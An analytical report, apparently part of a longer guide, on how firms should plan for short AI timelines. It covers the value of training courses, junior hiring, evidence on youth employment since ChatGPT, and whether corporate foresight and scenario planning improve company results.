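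A move within one company should be easier than these national figures suggest. Andy Yap, who teaches organisational behaviour at INSEAD, argues in the business school's *AI & Jobs* that employees who know the business can often learn new tools faster than newcomers can learn the organisation. He offers no data, and the argument is stronger for a new tool than for a new profession. Tax accountants' knowledge of the firm's clients would help them give advice but would not teach them to audit.

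### What a training course is worth

A course costs money at once and pays it back over years, which is a problem if the skill may not last. Suppose a course costs *c* and brings in an extra *b* at the end of each year. The company discounts future money at a rate *r*, and each year there is a chance *h* that the skill becomes obsolete. The chance that the skill is still useful in year *t* is then (1 − *h*) multiplied by itself *t* − 1 times, so the net value of the course is:

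$$V = \sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\frac{b(1-h)^{t-1}}{(1+r)^{t}} - c = \frac{b}{r+h} - c$$

Suppose a training course costs $20,000 and brings in $8,000 a year until the skill becomes obsolete, and the company uses a discount rate of 8%. If the skill has a 5% chance of becoming obsolete each year, the course has a net present value of about $41,500. If the chance is 50%, the company loses about $6,200. The company breaks even when *h* = *b*/*c* − *r*, where *h* is the yearly chance of obsolescence, *b* is the yearly benefit, *c* is the cost of the course and *r* is the discount rate. In this example, the break-even chance is 32%.

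The *h* at which a course breaks even depends only on the ratio of its yearly benefit to its cost, so cheap courses can break even at a much higher *h*. A $2,000 course that brought in $1,600 a year would pay for itself as long as *h* was below 72%. IMD recommends training people by giving a team two weeks to solve a real problem with AI, which would easily pay for itself if it brought a return close to that. Long courses also earn nothing until they end, and at an *h* of 20%, a skill has only about an even chance of outlasting a three-year course.

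Broad skills can be a better investment than narrow ones that bring in more each year. Suppose a firm can train an accountant either to use a particular tax program or to explain difficult decisions to clients. The first skill brings in $8,000 a year at an *h* of 30%, and the second brings in $6,000 a year at an *h* of 10%. If each course costs $20,000, the first has a net value of about $1,100 and the second about $13,300.

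The formula doesn't account for employees who leave and take the skill with them. The simplest correction is to add the yearly chance of leaving to *h*. At the accounting firm, where that chance is 12%, the break-even point for the $20,000 course falls from 32% to 20%. The skill is just as valuable, but part of the benefit goes to the employee or another employer, so the firm might reasonably ask the employee to share the cost.

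It also assumes that the danger is the same every year. That is reasonable for a computer program that a better one could replace at any time. But someone with a short AI timeline expects a skill to be safe for a while and then to lose most of its value at once. If the skill taught in the $20,000 course were certain to last three years and then became worthless, the company would gain about $600, but if it lasted only two years, the company would lose about $5,700. In the fast scenario, software takes over tax returns in mid-2028, so a course in preparing them that ended in early 2027 would be too late to recover its cost.

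When forecasters disagree about *h*, the team should calculate the course's value under each forecast and then average the values. Suppose half of the forecasters say 5% and half say 50%, and the firm allows for the 12% of staff who leave. The course gains $12,000 if the first group is right and loses about $8,600 if the second is, so on average it gains about $1,700. A planner who put the average *h* of 27.5% into the formula would get a loss of about $3,200 and cancel a course worth running. The results differ because the company can't lose more than the price of the course, but it keeps gaining for as long as the skill stays useful.

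### Juniors and the supply of seniors

Junior accountants learn to spot odd figures by preparing simple tax returns, which is also the first task that software takes over. An accounting firm can save money now by hiring fewer juniors, but it will then have fewer people to promote to senior roles later.

Suppose a junior costs the firm $90,000 more over four years than their work is worth, because software could do most of it. Suppose also that a senior trained in-house saves the firm $30,000 a year compared with one recruited from a competitor. If the junior joins at the start of 2027 and becomes a senior at the start of 2031, the firm breaks even at the start of 2034.

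A firm would spend even less if it let competitors train beginners and then hired their senior staff, but this works only if some competitors keep training. Victoria Sevcenko, a strategy professor writing in INSEAD's article, calls this a coordination problem. No single firm has much incentive to train workers who may leave, and AI lets firms avoid hiring beginners altogether. She recommends apprenticeship subsidies, tax incentives for companies that keep hiring at entry level, and early-career programmes in the public sector.

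A shortage of seniors would correct part of the problem without any subsidy. If so many firms stopped training that each senior trained in-house saved the accounting firm $60,000 a year instead of $30,000, the firm would break even in mid-2032. But competitors would then have a strong reason to poach its seniors, so it would have to give them much of the saving in higher pay.

Short timelines weaken the usual argument for hiring juniors, because a firm won't run short of seniors if AI can do their work too. Hassabis's predicted range for AGI ends in late 2029, more than a year before a junior hired in 2027 would become a senior. A shortage appears only if AI takes over junior work soon and senior work much later, so the foresight team has to forecast the gap between those two dates. Existing seniors could cover a two-year gap by retiring a little later, but a fifteen-year gap would leave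 a firm that had stopped training juniors seriously short of seniors.

The firm could also recover more easily from hiring too many juniors than from hiring too few. If it hires 20 juniors in 2027 and AI soon does everything, it loses at most $1.8 million and can stop hiring the next year. If it hires none for four years and the uneven scenario happens, it will have no new seniors of its own from 2031 to 2034, just when the regulator wants a named person behind every significant judgement, and it won't be able to make up the missed years of training by spending more in 2031. A reduced intake each year therefore makes sense for a firm that is unsure of the gap, but not for one that is confident AGI is near.

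Those juniors still need work they can learn from. When companies retrain existing staff, BCG advises them to keep their entry-level jobs and expect more of the people in them, though the executives it interviewed complain that schools don't prepare people for this. Phanish Puranam, also at INSEAD, suggests judging software partly by what it teaches its users and what it causes them to forget. The accounting firm could have its juniors prepare one return in ten by hand and then explain every difference from the software's version. This would take longer than letting the software do all ten, and the $90,000 should include the cost of the extra time.

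### Hiring of young people since 2022

Employers seem to be hiring fewer beginners for office jobs, though researchers disagree about how far AI is responsible. The most detailed evidence comes from Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford University, who use records from the payroll company ADP. They follow the same firms, which together have 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees in any month, from January 2021 to June 2026. They sort occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could help with.

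Between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs is 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones. This gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues find no sign of widespread job losses across the economy. The gap among young workers comes from reduced hiring rather than more departures.

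*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary of research results, reports that declines in employment are concentrated where people mostly use AI to automate tasks. Where people use it mainly to help them work, employment is flat or rising. Young workers have lost ground in occupations that depend on knowledge found in textbooks and written procedures, while experienced workers have gained in those that depend on practice. Accounting firms employ both young and experienced workers, often on the same client.

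In France too, Bergeaud and colleagues found that since the end of 2022, permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in occupations whose tasks generative AI can most easily do or assist with. The study covers more than 1,500 occupations, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026). Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) reports a 28% fall in junior hiring for office jobs, and Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the loss at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. Yet firms that use AI intensively do not employ significantly fewer people in total than other firms, which may be partly because fewer of their existing staff are leaving.

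In November 2026, the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, a group co-founded by the former US commerce secretary Gina Raimondo, compared American white-collar employment with its growth trend from 2005 to 2019. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that the country now has about 31.9 million such jobs, 1.5 million fewer than the trend would predict. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers say that employers never hired the missing workers.

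They also found that in industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job advertisements in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its average since 2021. In the economy as a whole, it barely changed. If 40 advertisements in 100 were normally for beginners, a drop of that size would leave 37 to 39. This is a much smaller change than the French figure, perhaps because employers can keep advertising jobs they are in no hurry to fill.

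Statistics Canada reached a different conclusion the same month, which MoneySense reported under the headline *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. An earlier study by the agency, *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026), found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, whether or not an occupation was exposed to AI. Signal49's *AI on the Horizon* reports that businesses have hired less since language models became widely available, but regardless of exposure to AI. It also reports that almost 90% of Canadian firms that adopted AI saw no change in employment.

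### How much of the decline AI explains

None of these studies can show how many young people would have found work if nobody had invented ChatGPT. The American trend line is the weakest evidence on this point, since anything that slowed white-collar hiring after 2019 would contribute to the shortfall. Irwin and Brown note the researchers' warning that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of it. Mehdi and Frenette, who wrote the earlier Canadian study, list trade tensions with the United States and rapid demographic change among the other possible causes.

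The Stanford comparison is better because high interest rates affect occupations exposed and unexposed to AI alike, unless some are more sensitive to rates. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI with the fifth least exposed, and found that young people's employment fell 18 percentage points further in the most exposed group. They also tested several rival explanations. The gap was unchanged when they adjusted for sensitivity to interest rates, and fell to 15 points when they adjusted for remote work.

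Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation made a much bigger difference, halving the gap to 9 points. With education, interest rates and remote work all included, the gap was 8 points and no longer statistically significant. The uncertainty range runs from a fall of about 19 points to a rise of about 3, so the result is compatible with a large effect of AI or with none. Exposed occupations employ many graduates, and a general hiring freeze hurts new graduates most because they have no job to keep, so a freeze could explain part of the gap. But AI may also affect graduates most because it is good at what universities teach, in which case adjusting for education removes part of the effect the researchers want to measure.

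The data have two other weaknesses. Exposed and unexposed occupations had already diverged at times before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic, and the gap is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. But the gap has kept growing long after interest rates peaked. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, also finds that new graduates with the most exposed degrees have fared worse, with initial employment down by 5 percentage points and earnings down by 13%.

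Researchers disagree on whether AI's effect shows up in jobs or in pay. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a study from the investment firm Apollo, compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025 using records of actual AI use. It found a 6.7% decline in real wage growth in heavily exposed occupations after 2023 and no detectable effect on employment. The Stanford team found a change in employment but not in base pay. The pay results are harder to reconcile than the employment results, which may be compatible because people aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample and their job losses would be hard to see in a total for all ages.

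An employer should be particularly careful about copying its competitors' cuts. Companies may have hired fewer juniors because AI was already doing the work, or because they expected it to do so soon. In the second case, the decline in hiring reflects their forecasts, and an accounting firm that treated it as evidence of what AI can do would be counting those forecasts twice. The firm can learn more from its own trial returns. It could also benefit from the decline, because even a reduced intake could be stronger than usual if good graduates are struggling to find work.

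### What employers have said about their plans

Employers more often announce a number or a rule than publish the estimates behind it. In the best-known example, cited in IMD's article, IBM's chief executive said in 2023 that the company would pause thousands of hires because AI could replace 30% of its back-office roles in five years, or by 2028. That is about 7% a year, which many companies could achieve by not replacing people who leave. The plan was less drastic than it sounded, and IBM could have reversed it if AI had performed worse than expected. But a single percentage for a whole class of jobs can't be checked task by task, and it doesn't separate what AI could do from what IBM would let it do.

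DHL and Shopify have disclosed how they introduce AI, which helps planners even without headcount figures. DHL's works councils, which represent its German employees, took six months to agree on AI guidelines. A similar employer whose software was ready in January would have to plan to staff its phones as before until at least July. Shopify told all its employees to start using AI tools. That may make each employee more productive, but it is unclear whether the company will then want fewer employees or more work done.

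The Banque de France surveyed about 7,000 firms between February and April 2026. Genre and Parpais report that two-thirds of those with 20 or more employees used generative AI, mainly in support functions. The firms expected it to reduce employment moderately over the next three years and to bring larger gains in productivity. These are managers' expectations, and few managers have any record of forecasting AI. Comparing their answers with the same firms' payrolls in 2029 would show how much weight to give the next survey.

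An IMD article argues that companies are in too much of a hurry, because people consistently overestimate how fast a technology will transform business and underestimate how deeply. It cites blockchain and the metaverse, examples that suit its argument, but most AI forecasters have recently made the opposite mistake. Its advice to make reversible decisions quickly and irreversible ones slowly is sounder. Pausing recruitment for a year is reversible, while dismissing experienced staff mostly isn't. A pause that lasts four years also becomes hard to reverse, without anyone having chosen that, so somebody should have to renew it each year.

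*Transformative AI and Firms* (Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs, 2025) looks further ahead, to a world with a "datacenter full of geniuses" in every field, a phrase borrowed from Dario Amodei. Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs mainly pose research questions about how firms in that world would be organised, what they would invest in and how they would compete, and they describe the difficulties of measuring the answers. Chatterji became OpenAI's chief economist in 2024, but he is also at Duke University, his co-authors work at other universities, and the paper presents only their own views.

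An economist at OpenAI regards the structure of such firms as an open question, so the accounting firm should not put much trust in the last column of its task table. That column assumes that the tax department of 2031 will do the same five tasks with fewer people. This is reasonable in the slow scenario, where most work stays the same. In the fast scenario, clients might want one person to handle both their taxes and their business plans with the help of a dozen agents, and the firm would have no department for that person. BCG's interviews suggest that something similar is already happening in technology companies, where engineers, designers and product managers are taking on parts of one another's jobs. The firm could prepare by giving each recruit a year in tax and a year in advice, which would also help in the uneven scenario, where advice is short of staff.

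## Whether foresight teams improve company results

Companies have not been planning for short AI timelines long enough to show whether doing so improves their results. Researchers have studied corporate foresight in general, which includes tracking new technologies, writing scenarios and testing new businesses. Companies that do this well tend to earn more, but it is hard to tell whether foresight is the reason.

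### A seven-year comparison of European companies

*Corporate foresight and its impact on firm performance* (Rohrbeck and Kum, 2018) compares large European companies' answers to a survey in late 2008 with their results in 2015. Ten questions measured how much foresight each company needed, some by asking how complex its surroundings were, such as how many competitors it had, and others by asking how quickly they changed. The higher of the two scores counted as the company's need, on a scale of one to four.

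Another 35 questions measured how well the company noticed change, worked out what it meant, and tested a response with prototypes or new ventures. For these questions, only the lowest of the three scores counted, so an insurer that wrote excellent scenarios about AI but never tried the software would get a poor rating. Rohrbeck and Kum then sorted the companies by comparing each one's foresight practices with its need for foresight.

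| Group | Practice compared with need | Share of companies in 2008 | Average profitability in 2015 | Growth in market value, 2008 to 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vigilant | Equal | 36% | 16% | 75% |
| Neurotic | Higher | 16% | 10% | −6% |
| Vulnerable | One level lower | 48%, with the next group | 10% | 38% |
| In danger | Two or more levels lower | | 9% | −1% |
| Average | | | 12% | 25% |

Vigilant companies made up 63% of those in the top fifth of their industry for profitability and 24% of those in the bottom fifth. The neurotic group did badly even though it practised more foresight than it seemed to need. In EDHEC's *Ways to take action*, Rohrbeck suggests that companies too focused on the future lose touch with the present. But the neurotic group was small. It had about 13 companies in the original survey, and fewer of them had a market value to track.

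The whole sample was small, too. Of the 467 companies invited, 135 took part and 83 gave usable answers. Rohrbeck and Kum found profit figures for 70 of these 83 and market values for 42. If ten of the 42 were vigilant and one of them had grown by 400%, the other nine would have averaged only 39%, compared with 75% for all ten. Rohrbeck and Kum treated any difference above 15% as significant instead of running a statistical test.

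### Other explanations for the difference

Companies with foresight teams may do better simply because profitable companies can afford such teams. *Polyscene* (2026), a paper on automating scenario planning, describes structured scenario planning as largely limited to organisations that can support a dedicated team. Rohrbeck and Kum checked for this effect using profits in 2008 and found that the most profitable companies were less well prepared than the least profitable ones, which counts against the simplest version of this explanation.

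Other explanations are still possible. A struggling company might have hired a new chief executive in 2007 who cut costs and also set up a foresight team, and the cost-cutting could explain its recovery. Companies also tend to move back towards their industry's average after a bad year, so a group that started low would rise even without foresight. This could help explain why 40% of the vigilant companies moved up in their industry's ranking, but not why the group ended above average.

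The questionnaire also measured good management in general, since it asked whether employees shared information freely across the company and often challenged basic assumptions. The size of the difference also suggests that foresight was not the only cause. If profitability here means a share of revenue, four extra percentage points would be worth €40 million a year to a company with sales of €1 billion. Even a quarter of that would far exceed the cost of a foresight team of three or four people.

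Surviving companies may also be over-represented. A company that prepared extensively for the wrong future and went bankrupt in 2011 would have had no profits to report in 2015. Rohrbeck and Kum don't explain why they could not find figures for 13 of the 83 companies, which might have gone bankrupt, been bought or stayed private. They recommend that later studies use larger samples and account for past performance, research spending and ownership.

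Earlier work has the same problem. Phelps, Chan and Kapsalis found in 2001 that companies using scenario planning grew faster and earned higher profits and returns on capital. *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) points out that stronger companies may have been more likely to use scenarios. It adds that firms are hard to compare over time because they rarely publicise how they make strategy and each practises scenario planning differently.

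Later research has not settled the question. *Corporate foresight* (Marinković, Al-Tabbaa and colleagues, 2022) reviewed the field and found it fragmented. *The Impact of Strategic Foresight on Innovation* (Linares-Barbero and De La Vega, 2025) examined 46 articles and called the research inconsistent. In a newer survey of 500 organisations, Backler and Iny (2026) of BCG found that more advanced foresight was associated with 5% better financial performance. This figure is more believable, but the organisations assessed themselves, and BCG sells advice on foresight.

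### Experiments on scenario planning

Experiments can show whether scenarios change people's judgement, but not whether the company profits. Phadnis and colleagues ran three one-day workshops for American transport planners who had to advise on real investments. In one, 27 experts chose how firmly to commit money to 13 kinds of infrastructure, such as ports and border crossings. The share of their answers favouring the least flexible option fell from 65% before the workshop to 50% after they had worked through several scenarios.

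There was no control group, so a day of discussion without scenarios might have had a similar effect. Nobody has checked whether the flexible choices turned out better. Still, a foresight team would want to see this change in a board that was about to sign a ten-year lease.

In a second workshop, at an ocean port, each expert first studied a single scenario. When experts changed their minds about an investment that was useful in their scenario, 63% of the changes were in its favour, compared with 47% for all investments. Whoever picks the scenarios can therefore influence the decision, which is a reason to have someone outside the foresight team review them. Experts who had been certain of a judgement changed it 37% of the time, about half the overall rate, so the people a company most needs to persuade may also be the hardest to persuade.

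Laboratory evidence is mixed. In *Overcoming strategic persistence*, working through several scenarios helped players in a business simulation make the change of strategy they needed to succeed, though the effect depended on how well they had been doing. *The effects of scenario planning on perceptions of organizational agility* found no significant change in participants' perceptions of their organisation's agility. *Forecasting* (2020), a broad review of the field, reports that scenarios improve forecasts only in some circumstances. In one case, seeing an opposing scenario made forecasters more confident in their original predictions.

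The same review finds that decision-makers like receiving scenarios anyway, so their satisfaction is a poor measure of a foresight team's worth. *Why companies must change their approach to corporate foresight* (Schwarz and Kleine, 2025) surveyed 400 senior executives at very large companies. It found that 97% of the companies agreed that foresight helps the organisation learn, but only 43% used it for long-term strategic planning. Because nearly all of them agreed that foresight helps with learning, that answer can't be used to tell a good team from a bad one.

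### Mintzberg's criticism of formal planning

The management professor Henry Mintzberg doubted that specialist planners could produce good strategies. In *The Fall and Rise of Strategic Planning* (1994), he argued that formal planning wrongly assumed companies could predict the future. They can predict seasonal sales, he wrote, but hardly ever a technological breakthrough or a sudden price rise. He mocked a famous textbook's advice to plan as far ahead as a company could forecast to within 20%, because no company can know in advance how far ahead its forecasts will be that accurate.

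He also objected to separating planners from the business, because planners then rely on summaries that arrive late and leave out what salespeople and customers say. A foresight team at the insurer's headquarters might read that software settled a fifth of simple claims last month and never hear that handlers had to reopen many of them.

Mintzberg's third objection was that no procedure can create a strategy. Strategies often grow out of small experiments, as when a salesperson persuades an unusual customer to try a product and colleagues then find more customers like that one. He added that artificial intelligence had failed to improve on human intuition in strategy, which was a fair comment in 1994. AI systems now rival superforecasters on short-range questions, though forecasting is only one part of making a strategy.

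Planners usually blamed their failures on a lack of support from top management, but Mintzberg argues in *Rethinking Strategic Planning* that no management technique had ever had more support. General Electric had the best-known planning system in America until Jack Welch became chief executive and scrapped it in the early 1980s. Mintzberg asks whether planning there had too much support.

Planners reply more convincingly that they are trying to help managers recognise change sooner, which doesn't require a correct prediction. Arie de Geus, a former head of planning at Shell, said the real purpose of planning was to change decision-makers' mental models. His colleague Pierre Wack had already said that Shell's scenarios would be "like water on a stone" unless they changed how decision-makers pictured reality (*Scenario-Based Planning*, The Systems Thinker). Mintzberg cites de Geus with approval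 and wants planners to ask difficult questions, so the two disagree less than they first appear to. An accounting firm that has already practised responding to a client's demand for a 60% price cut could benefit even if the scenario got the year wrong.

De Geus's evidence for faster recognition is weak, however. He studied companies between 200 and 700 years old and found that they had usually noticed change and acted before it became a crisis. His study could not have included companies that noticed change just as early but went bankrupt anyway.

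### How foresight work fails

Often, nobody has to respond to a foresight team's report. Schoemaker and Phadnis (2025), in *How to Make Scenario Planning Stick*, describe a city water utility whose planners wrote varied scenarios of supply and demand. Most operational managers did not know what to do with them, and few were interested when someone proposed a similar exercise ten years later. At an American transport company, the managers who had written scenarios about electric trucks were reluctant to present them to top executives. One engineer worried that scenarios would look like fiction to people trained to argue from data.

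Making scenarios compulsory doesn't solve this. *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) summarises a study of climate scenarios in the public reports of 24 large Australian companies. Many treated the exercise as a formality, and only some could identify a resulting change in investment, business model or risk management. If a regulator required AI scenarios from insurers, many insurers might treat them the same way.

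Scenarios can also be too alike to test anything. Chermack and colleagues give the example of NASA's Johnson Space Center, whose new director asked in 2005 for a twenty-year strategy. A team chosen from outside the leadership wrote three scenarios, one of which had the centre linking NASA with commercial and foreign partners. Many leaders thought commercial human spaceflight was unrealistic. At a retreat in 2006 they rejected the scenarios and wrote their own, which kept the old assumptions. The insurer would make the same mistake if its three scenarios had claims software arriving in 2029, 2031 and 2034 but people still approving every payment.

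The rejected ideas later took hold at NASA. The centre formed alliances with industry, appointed a chief technologist and moved towards the partnership role. One of the study's two authors had worked at NASA for more than three decades, so the account is well informed but not independent. The case suggests that a team's first meeting with the board is a poor basis for judging it.

Other teams end up supporting whatever the chief executive already believes. Mintzberg studied a supermarket chain whose leader had decided to expand into shopping centres. The planners worked out how many stores to open and when, but did not decide whether to expand. Mintzberg considers this a legitimate job for planners, and it is if everyone understands their role. It becomes a failure when the board believes the planners have also tested the idea. Companies may find this failure hard to notice, since Schwarz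 and Kleine found that 66% rated their own use of internal foresight highly.

Some foresight work has also succeeded. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions* reports that a scenario of a deregulated, global market led managers at the delivery company UPS to make a 2001 acquisition that gave it retail locations. Companies can rarely trace a purchase so clearly to a scenario, and without records made at the time, managers may remember the link as stronger than it was.

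### What a company can measure within two years

Profit is too crude a measure of a foresight team over two years. Suppose the insurer's team costs $1 million a year and might prevent a $30 million mistake with the claims centre. Over two years, the team pays for itself if it raises the chance of avoiding the mistake by about seven percentage points. Nobody could detect an improvement that small from a single decision, so the insurer needs measures it can observe more often.

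A company can score its foresight team's forecasts with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the team gives an event a 70% chance and it happens, the team scores 0.09, while an executive who said 40% scores 0.36. The comparison between them matters more than either score, because everyone scores well on easy questions.

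The insurer would need many questions to tell skill from luck. If the gap between the two forecasters' scores typically varied by 0.2 from one question to the next, the average gap over ten questions would have to exceed about 0.13 to be convincing. Over 40 questions, an average gap of about 0.06 would be enough. Questions that all depend on the same AI system provide less evidence than the same number of independent questions.

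To find out whether the team changes decisions, the company can ask each sponsor to write down the planned budget, size and start date before seeing the team's advice. Choosing at random which proposals the team reviews would be a stronger test. The claims centre is too important to risk going unreviewed, but smaller projects are suitable. Suppose the team reviews 12 of 24 proposals, and sponsors substantially change five of those and only one of the others. If the same six would have changed anyway, there would be about an 8% chance of at least five being in the reviewed half, so the result is encouraging but not conclusive. The company should also ask someone outside the team to judge whether the changes were improvements, because otherwise the team could raise its score by asking for pointless changes.

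Schoemaker and Phadnis describe a chemical producer, which they call Alchemy, that tested its Asian supply chain strategy against four scenarios in about 2011 and later checked what became of its decisions. By mid-2014, projects that suited most of the scenarios had advanced smoothly, while the company was suspending those that suited only one. This shows that the scenarios were still influencing decisions three years later. It is weaker evidence that the scenarios were right, because managers had deliberately given priority to projects that suited several of them.

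The time from signpost to action is the most direct test of the planners' claim about faster recognition. The accounting firm could record when an event happened, when the team noticed it and when the responsible person decided what to do. If a fifth large client demanded a fixed price on 3 March, the team noticed on 20 April and the head of tax decided on 15 May, the response took 73 days. The team took 48 of those days to notice, so a faster decision by the head of tax could have shortened the response by at most 25 days.

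How often a foresight team reviews signals limits how quickly it can respond to them. At the US Defense Logistics Agency, which supplies the armed forces, 15 experts rated about 100 signals of change each quarter and picked the 20 to 30 most relevant for debate. Schoemaker and Phadnis say this system allowed the agency to spot a slowdown in the commercial use of radio tags early enough to adjust its plans. With a quarterly review, though, a signal can wait three months before anyone discusses it. The accounting firm could check its few signposts every month and leave the longer list for the quarterly meeting. It should also count false alarms, because a team that raised one every week would have an excellent response time, but people would soon stop listening to it.
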